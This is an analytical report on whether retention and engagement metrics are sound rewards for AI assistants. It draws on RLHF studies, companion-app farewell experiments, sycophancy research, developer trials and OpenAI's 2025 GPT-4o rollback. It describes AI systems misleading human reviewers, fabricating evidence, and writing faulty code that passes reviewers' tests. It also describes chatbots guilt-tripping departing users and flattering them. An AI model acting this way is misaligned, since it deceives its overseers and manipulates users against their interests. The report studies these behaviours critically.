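Approval rose in every case, but the answers were hardly more correct. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that reviewers wrote. Reviewers were still making an effort, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

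Wen and colleagues found that the story model already fabricated evidence before reinforcement learning, when it had only been trained to imitate existing answers and arguments. It had learned to fabricate from that text, and the reward made its fabrications more persuasive.

There is also a serious dispute about whether ordinary training would produce this result. In a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although stories averaged about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Carroll also worked on the simulated-approval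 study.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with full stories, a newer model and reasoning before each answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or some other part of the original set-up must have contributed to the reward hacking.

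According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considers limited information part of a realistic experiment, because human reviewers also lack information. The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that rewarding feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in released products trained on users' feedback. (OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered its users in 2025, is the best-known example.)

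The human study is still good evidence that these models misled people, but weak evidence about how often normal training has that effect. The danger is greatest when the reward can't be based on a check of the answer and the user can't check it either. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar area of law may leave satisfied with a wrong answer and renew the subscription, and the company would record both the satisfaction and the renewal as successes.

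### What companion apps say to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and two colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye.

GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion chatbot, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the responses to 200 farewells on each app and looked for emotional manipulation, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

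| App | Farewells that met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative responses, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and about one in eight described holding the user back, sometimes physically. These responses came after only four exchanges, so they did not require a long relationship with the user.

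### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such responses work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The software then prompted everyone to say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six responses at random, and people could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these responses in a short exchange with a fictional company's companion app, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments, although the plain goodbye was slightly less warm in the second.

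| Response to the goodbye | Extra time spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
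| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative responses kept people longer than a plain goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times as much engagement, but the multiple is large because people sent almost nothing after a plain goodbye. The most effective response kept them for an extra 82 seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

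De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt after Jessie's response, then tested which feelings could statistically account for the extra use. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for any of it. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after every manipulative response, but not for the extra time, probably because people wrote short protests and left. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence for the effect on time, because the researchers randomly assigned Jessie's responses but not participants' feelings.

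The messages support this account. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative response. In about three quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and in over 40% they were being polite. When Jessie said it had one more thing to say, everyone in the sample who replied showed curiosity.

These results suggest how a reward based on when conversations end could teach a chatbot to hold on to users who are trying to leave. Under Chai's rule with *K* set at 2, a response counts as good if the user sends at least two more messages. After a plain goodbye, people sent 0.23 messages on average, so at most 12% can have sent two or more, and the rule would label at least 88% of plain goodbyes bad. The response in which the chatbot had one more thing to say drew 3.60 messages on average, so the rule would label it good much more often. It would do so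 even if the user's two messages were "No, I really have to go" and "Bye!"

The second experiment suggests that training on retention would discourage some tactics but not the most effective one. Grabbing the user's arm raised the intention to leave for good by 28 points, and claiming to exist only for the user raised it by 24. Having one more thing to say did not significantly change that intention, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

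But these people had read only one exchange and were imagining the app, and someone who met the same trick every evening might tire of it. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had begun to push them away from character chatbots. The experiment with Jessie was also partly artificial, because people said goodbye when the software told them to rather than when they had their own reason to leave.

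### Reward, design or imitation?

In their audit of companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues document what the apps say but leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of further training. Companies that earn more when people stay have a motive to encourage the behaviour, but that doesn't show which of the three caused it.

The ranking of the six apps does not support the idea that training on conversation endings explains the differences in manipulation between them. Chai is the only one described above as using endings as a reward, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that showed any. However, Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, its rate might have been even lower without that reward, and the other companies may use stronger rewards of the same kind.

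Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), shows that a companion app can let people leave. But it differs from the other apps in its instructions, its business model and perhaps its underlying model, so its score of zero doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

Some of the clinging may come from how the characters are described. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character's description can call for possessiveness. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF" after Character.AI recommended it. If that character objected to a goodbye, it would be following its description, even if the model had never been rewarded for keeping users.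 Character.AI would still be responsible for recommending it.

Companions may also try to keep users from leaving because they imitate human text, since people often tell a guest that it is too early to leave. None of the farewell experiments tested this explanation. A test would compare the same companion, with the same instructions, before and after the company trained it on feedback. If it tried to keep users from leaving just as often before that training, the reward would not be the cause. Removing the character's description from both versions would show how much of the behaviour came from the designers.

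Evidence of deliberate design is much clearer when the words are part of the app's interface. Shen and colleagues describe an example in their study of 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. When someone tried to delete an account, Character.AI displayed a pop-up warning that the user would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". One user called the message manipulative and objected that children would read it just before deleting their accounts.

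The pop-up was a fixed message, so it is evidence of what the company decided rather than what a chatbot learned in conversation. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, says that deliberate design decisions by some companies help keep people online regardless of their health or safety. It is unclear from the posts how many people the message stopped from leaving, and people who write about addiction on Reddit are not typical users.

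Design and reward can also overlap. If a company wrote several versions of a deletion message and kept the one after which the fewest people left, its staff would have written every word, but users' departures would have determined which version it kept. Shen and colleagues do not report whether Character.AI tested its message this way.

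## Do people keep using systems that do not help them?

Some people keep using systems that do not help them, but coming back is usually better evidence of value than a click or a rating. People rate an answer just after reading it. A month later, they know whether the code it gave them worked and whether they would rather have spent the time on something else, and they can stop using the system as a result.

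Repeated use also reduces the effect of chance on people's judgments. Suppose an assistant is worth using and each visit has a 70% chance of giving the right impression of it. A person who goes by the majority of nine visits will then be right 90% of the time. But this works only if the wrong impressions are independent of each other. If the assistant makes work feel faster than it is, it will probably do so on every visit, and the person will learn no more from nine visits than from one. People may also judge an assistant correctly and fail to act on it, or stay because everyone they know has stayed.

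### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a user to a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. Like this host, the platform in their model tries to help and does harm only because it misreads what people do.

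The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Its interest survives each item with probability *q*, and while it is interested it gains *v* per item on average. Every item also costs *W*, the value of what the person could have been doing instead. The expected number of items in a visit is:

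1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The expected benefit to the reflective self is:

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the app becomes more moreish.

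| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | None, because the person quits | 0 |

Visits nearly double in length while the benefit falls by 90%, and then the person quits without warning. The company can't detect the fall from visit length, because better content could lengthen visits just as much. For example, if *p* stayed at zero and *q* rose to 0.947, visits would also average 19 items, but the benefit would be 19 instead of 1.

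Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping content may also be worth more. If *v* were 2 + *p* in this example, the benefit would rise to 14.7 at about 12 items per visit and then fall to zero at just under 30.

In this model, whether people come back is a better guide than how long they stay, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But coming back shows only that the benefit is above zero. The person would return in each of the first four rows, although the fourth is worth a tenth of the first. Even that is true only if the reflective self controls the decision to open the app and foresees how the visit will go. Someone who opens it out of habit could return for months even though the visits leave them worse off. The return-time model of Agarwal and colleagues, unlike this one, allows impulse to cause the return. With a companion chatbot, a message that delays the user's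 goodbye would act like a higher *p*.

### What people would pay to be rid of social media

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. These people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. They may have been using social media because they had poor self-control or because everyone else was using it.

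Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this second situation a product market trap, in which a product's active users would prefer it not to exist. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), their later policy brief, describes a test for one with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they might later receive a real offer, chosen at random, if their answers implied they would accept it.

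| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while researchers ask other participants on campus to do so too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Every participant on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Retention reflects only the first row. A student who would need to be paid $55 to leave TikTok counts as a satisfied user, even if the same student would pay to have it switched off for everyone. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on their campus. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it, so TikTok looks worse on the first measure and Instagram on the second. Only 5% of respondents said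 the same of Maps, which the researchers included as an app with no social component.

Among people who kept using an app they wished did not exist, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users. They may well be better off on the app as long as their friends are on it, so they need not be mistaken or weak-willed. The result may be weaker outside universities, where social lives are less concentrated in one place.

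People face less social pressure to keep using an assistant for private conversations, because stopping doesn't leave them out of anything. But employers can pressure their staff to use AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that Shopify made reflexive use of AI "a baseline expectation" for all staff. An employee there would probably keep using an assistant even if it didn't help.

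### Flattering advice

People may also return to an assistant because it tells them what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

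Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from that forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. They then wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Half of those who read an endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who read criticism.

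In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering version rated themselves as about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

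In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

People stated these intentions after a single session, so the experiments don't show that anyone came back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also explain in a preprint with the same title that they instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a severe critic, and the researchers had no neutral version to compare. They also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live chats, so some people who saw no need to apologize may have been right.

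If people did act on these intentions, several weeks of use might not correct the mistake. Someone who never apologizes won't find out what an apology would have done, and will have no reason to blame the chatbot.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks, long enough to see their opinions change. They randomly assigned participants to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers set the warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, which they could strengthen or weaken.

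After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, which served as the measure of liking. The main measure of attachment, or wanting, was how sad they felt each week when their conversations ended.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 higher for being engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. First-day ratings would have greatly exaggerated the difference, which supports the case for waiting. But people kept wanting the relationship-seeking versions even as they liked them less. Sadness at parting was 6 points higher with these versions and rose faster over the month. Their users' interest in seeking AI companionship in future also rose by almost 6 points, although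 they found the chatbot no more helpful.

Kirk and colleagues grouped participants by how their scores for liking and wanting the chatbot changed. Both scores rose for 45%, but 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this second pattern for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points. When people also discussed emotional matters instead of politics, there was one extra case for every 11. The effects on attachment were largest at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that dose.

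Using the relationship-seeking versions for four weeks made no discernible difference to two scores that combined measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. A company that judged those versions by people's desire to continue would have overestimated the benefit.

The evidence on wanting has weaknesses, however. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are also sad to lose things that are good for them. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the rates did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The sessions were also scheduled, so the trial did not measure who would have come back unprompted.

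*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how the amount of use relates to loneliness. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

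People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than lighter users, and they socialized less with other people. These differences remained after Fang and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores on the same measures. But the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use, or a bad month may have caused both. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across the whole sample could have been seasonal.

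For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people with text. But the voices also changed how long people used the assistant, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the more expressive voice. People who choose to type for six minutes may differ from people who talk for six minutes because the voice is lively, so adjusting for time loses some of the protection against such differences that random assignment gives.

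### Developers who kept a tool that slowed them down

Programmers should find it easier to tell whether a tool helps, because they can time their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with then-current versions of Anthropic's Claude.

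The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use it, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 71 minutes with it, and the developer would think it had taken 48.

Developers could choose not to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. If they had judged its effect correctly and cared only about speed, they would have stopped using it whenever it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown. Developers remained over-optimistic even after using AI, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it and can compare the times.

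After the study, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, although only 44% had used it before. A company looking at retention would have counted this as a success.

The result comes from 16 developers working on code they knew extremely well, which left an assistant less to contribute. Becker and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that AI slowed down most developers, and they say better tools might speed up even these 16.

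The slowdown in METR's first trial was measured with tools from early 2025, so it does not show how current tools affect developers. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out no effect, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

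METR also believes that the new estimates are too low, because more developers now refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If AI saves a developer 5% of the time on six tasks and 50% on four others of equal length, the average saving is 23%. If she keeps the last four out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

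This is selection bias again, but here the keenest users are missing. Their refusal is also an extreme form of retention, since they turned down paid work to avoid giving up the tool. They may be right about how much it helps them, but their refusals don't prove it, because the developers in the first trial were also confident that AI made them faster, and they were wrong. Some may also have refused because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

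Users can also be right that a system helps them even when it creates problems for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data to May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A developer's retention figures do not measure the extra time that colleagues spend reviewing that developer's AI-written code.

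### Ease, company, error or compulsion

People may value ease more than speed. One developer told Becker and colleagues that working with AI felt like less effort, and another said he "didn't really think about some of the problems", though a third developer noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain why 69% kept using Cursor. A tired programmer might sensibly prefer 71 minutes of easy work to 60 minutes of hard work, in which case retention would be an accurate measure of usefulness.

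The same argument applies to company, since a pleasant ten-minute conversation has some value even if it has no effect on loneliness scores four weeks later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points better with the relationship-seeking versions, although this advantage shrank over the month.

But this reply can justify any use of anything, because there could always be some pleasure that nobody measured. It also doesn't fit what the developers reported, because they thought they had gained speed rather than traded it for comfort. A researcher could test whether they would accept that trade by showing them their own timings and seeing whether they carried on. The table shows the results to expect from this test and two others under each explanation.

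| Test | People value the ease or company | People are mistaken about the benefit | People use it compulsively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show them their own measured results | They carry on | They use it less | They decide to use it less but don't manage to |
| Offer a limit on future use that they set in advance | Few want one | Few want one until they know their results | Many want one |
| Remove it for a month, then offer it back | Most want it back | Some find that they do as well without it | Many are glad of the break, but some relapse |

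None of these tests would detect a collective trap. Detecting one requires asking people, as Bursztyn and colleagues did, whether they would prefer everyone to lose the product or everyone to keep it.

A comparison product can help separate compulsion from ordinary habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games. The researchers predicted that people would not use the chatbot more than the games after the study ended. If people did use the chatbot more, habit alone would be a less convincing explanation, though they might just enjoy it more.

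Real users will often have several of these motives at once. The tests also rely on the assumption that people really want what they choose after seeing the evidence and having time to think. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. It can still be wrong in a particular case, such as when a person sets a strict limit on Sunday out of guilt and has a good reason to break it on Friday.

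## What do companies say they do with these signals, and what does the law require?

OpenAI says that it judges ChatGPT partly by whether people return, and it has promised not to train it to keep them on the site when that doesn't benefit them. The laws and proposals described below mostly regulate what a chatbot tells people and leave companies largely free to choose their training rewards. In the best-documented case of users' reactions misleading a company, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday because the updated model flattered people.

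### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For the update discussed there, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

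Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if ratings make up 20% of the reward, but loses by 0.72 to 0.68 if they make up 40%. If ratings started with no weight, two changes that each gave them 20% of the reward would look harmless when tested separately but produce flattery when combined.

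Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

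The problem was clear by Sunday, two days after the release. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It then restored an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that works depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, and later reporting suggests that one obvious measure would have favoured the flattering version of the model.

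### What reporters added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH won an A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In a December 2025 memo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the Wall Street Journal reported (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). According to the article, these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professionals' evaluations.

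According to passages from the Journal's article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quoted in a reader's notes, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. People involved in training said OpenAI had used these choices to train GPT-4o, in a process called "local user preference optimization". Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

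The table separates OpenAI's public statements from what reporters learned from employees.

| Subject | Stated publicly by OpenAI or Altman | Reported from employees |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback used in training | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Choices between pairs of responses |
| A/B test | Positive results; such tests cover ratings, preferences and "usage patterns" | Users were more likely to return daily to HH |
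| Testers' doubts | The model felt slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Staff opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy |
| Version restored | More balanced, though Altman called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic | Known internally as GG, and released in late March |

The two accounts of the testers' doubts are hard to reconcile. Both could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy outside the formal testing process, but OpenAI describes a much vaguer warning than the employees do.

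OpenAI reportedly trained the model on what people said they liked, then used return visits to help choose between finished versions. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe return visits as a reward in training. Choosing versions this way can still favour flattery, because a company that makes many versions and keeps the one with the most returning users selects for whatever brings people back.

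It also casts doubt on OpenAI's first remedy, because HH would have scored well on long-term satisfaction too if the company had measured it by daily returns. A longer test might have exposed the problem, but participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to a flattering chatbot.

The first strong evidence against the HH update came from vocal users, who complained as soon as they got it. One mocked its flattery by asking about a "soggy cereal cafe", which the chatbot said had potential, but users who enjoyed the flattery had no reason to complain.

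Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for many of these cases. GG, which replaced it, was also among the versions Altman had criticized. OpenAI kept GG partly because it was better at maths, science and coding.

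### Why returning users still matter to OpenAI

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had tracked since early 2023 how often people used the product. Some researchers questioned at the time why it mattered. In October 2025, according to four employees, he declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

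A company can meet that goal in different ways. If 700 people each use an assistant four days a week, it has 400 daily users on average. It can reach 420 by attracting 35 more people with the same habits or by getting the existing 700 to come 4.2 days a week. Attracting new users suggests the assistant has become useful to more people, but more frequent visits could reflect either usefulness or compulsion.

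Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling to keep subscribers.

Schechner and colleagues also report in the Journal that relying on user signals had significantly raised the number of daily users, which explains why the company finds these signals attractive. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to the quoted passages, pre-release versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. People may have come back more often because they valued the model's tone or the clarity of its answers, which tests of reasoning don't measure, but flattery would also increase use without improving test results.

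Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. LM Arena is a public leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' answers. Tangermann takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for engagement. That goes further than the quoted words, because a company can use ratings while also testing for flattery, as OpenAI had promised to do.

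OpenAI also bases decisions on non-use. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, some of whom protested that the newer model was colder. The share of users who choose a model doesn't measure how much they value it, or whether their attachment to it is good for them.

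In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was retiring two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5, citing "limited usage". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, only paying users could choose those models, and only through a settings menu. Some of the low usage therefore resulted from OpenAI's own restrictions on access.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's most direct public statement about engagement is *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). In it, the company says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks how often people come back, which it treats as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. But repeat use doesn't always mean that a tool is helping, since most of the developers in METR's first trial kept using one that had slowed them down.

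The same statement introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who presses the second tells OpenAI that they are leaving satisfied, which OpenAI wouldn't know if they had just left. OpenAI did not mention using these clicks as feedback, and people may press the button only to close the pop-up.

OpenAI's promise about training is in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how its models should behave. A section called "No other objectives", added in September 2025, forbids the assistant to pursue goals of its own, including "revenue or upsell". Developers and users can't override this section. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading to a paid plan, and the assistant should explain that the free plan may be enough.

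A rule about the assistant's goals doesn't necessarily limit how OpenAI trains it. Training can select habits that bring people back, such as praising every idea, without giving the model an aim to increase revenue. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) partly addresses this by describing the section as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

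The word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI decide which time counts as beneficial. If it treated return visits as proof of benefit, it could train for more of them without breaking the commitment. OpenAI also says the Model Spec does not cover the whole product or every detail of training. The commitment does not mention how OpenAI chooses between finished versions, a choice in which return visits reportedly mattered in April 2025.

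Another part of the Model Spec, added in October 2025, discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI also lists an August 2026 update, mainly about teenagers and false premises, but does not mention a change to either section.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, takes a similar position. The January 2026 version says Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It compares the right kind of engagement to seeing a friend because the friend adds something to your life, not because you feel compelled. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who wants working code needn't learn to write it. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but the document sets a standard for Claude's conduct and doesn't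 commit Anthropic to ignoring retention when choosing which model to release.

Meta makes no comparable promise for its character chatbots, which Nie and colleagues openly describe as "optimized for social engagement".

| Policy | Covers training? | Covers choice of version? | Covers product design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August 2025 statement | Only a general promise that it has changed how it uses feedback | Partly, since returning is a measure of success | Yes, through break reminders |
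| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, as a statement of intent | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, as a standard for Claude's behaviour | No | No |

Outsiders can check a model's behaviour more easily than its training. OpenAI has published test scenarios for its Model Spec and reports overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s per cent for its later GPT-5 models. Anyone could use similar scenarios to see whether a model flatters users or pressures them to stay. But a good score wouldn't show that user retention wasn't part of the training reward, since other training may have suppressed the behaviours being tested.

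In March 2026, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases resemble the "one more thing" response in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. The phrasing alone doesn't show whether the model learned it from a reward, and OpenAI didn't explain this in the release note.

*Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, proposes that companies disclose whether they optimize each mode of an assistant for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. It also proposes that they publish whether each release is more affirming than the last in the same scenarios. This comparison would have been useful in April 2025, because outsiders could have compared HH with the version before it. Outsiders would still have to inspect a company's records, or trust the company, to know what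 it optimizes for.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

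If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

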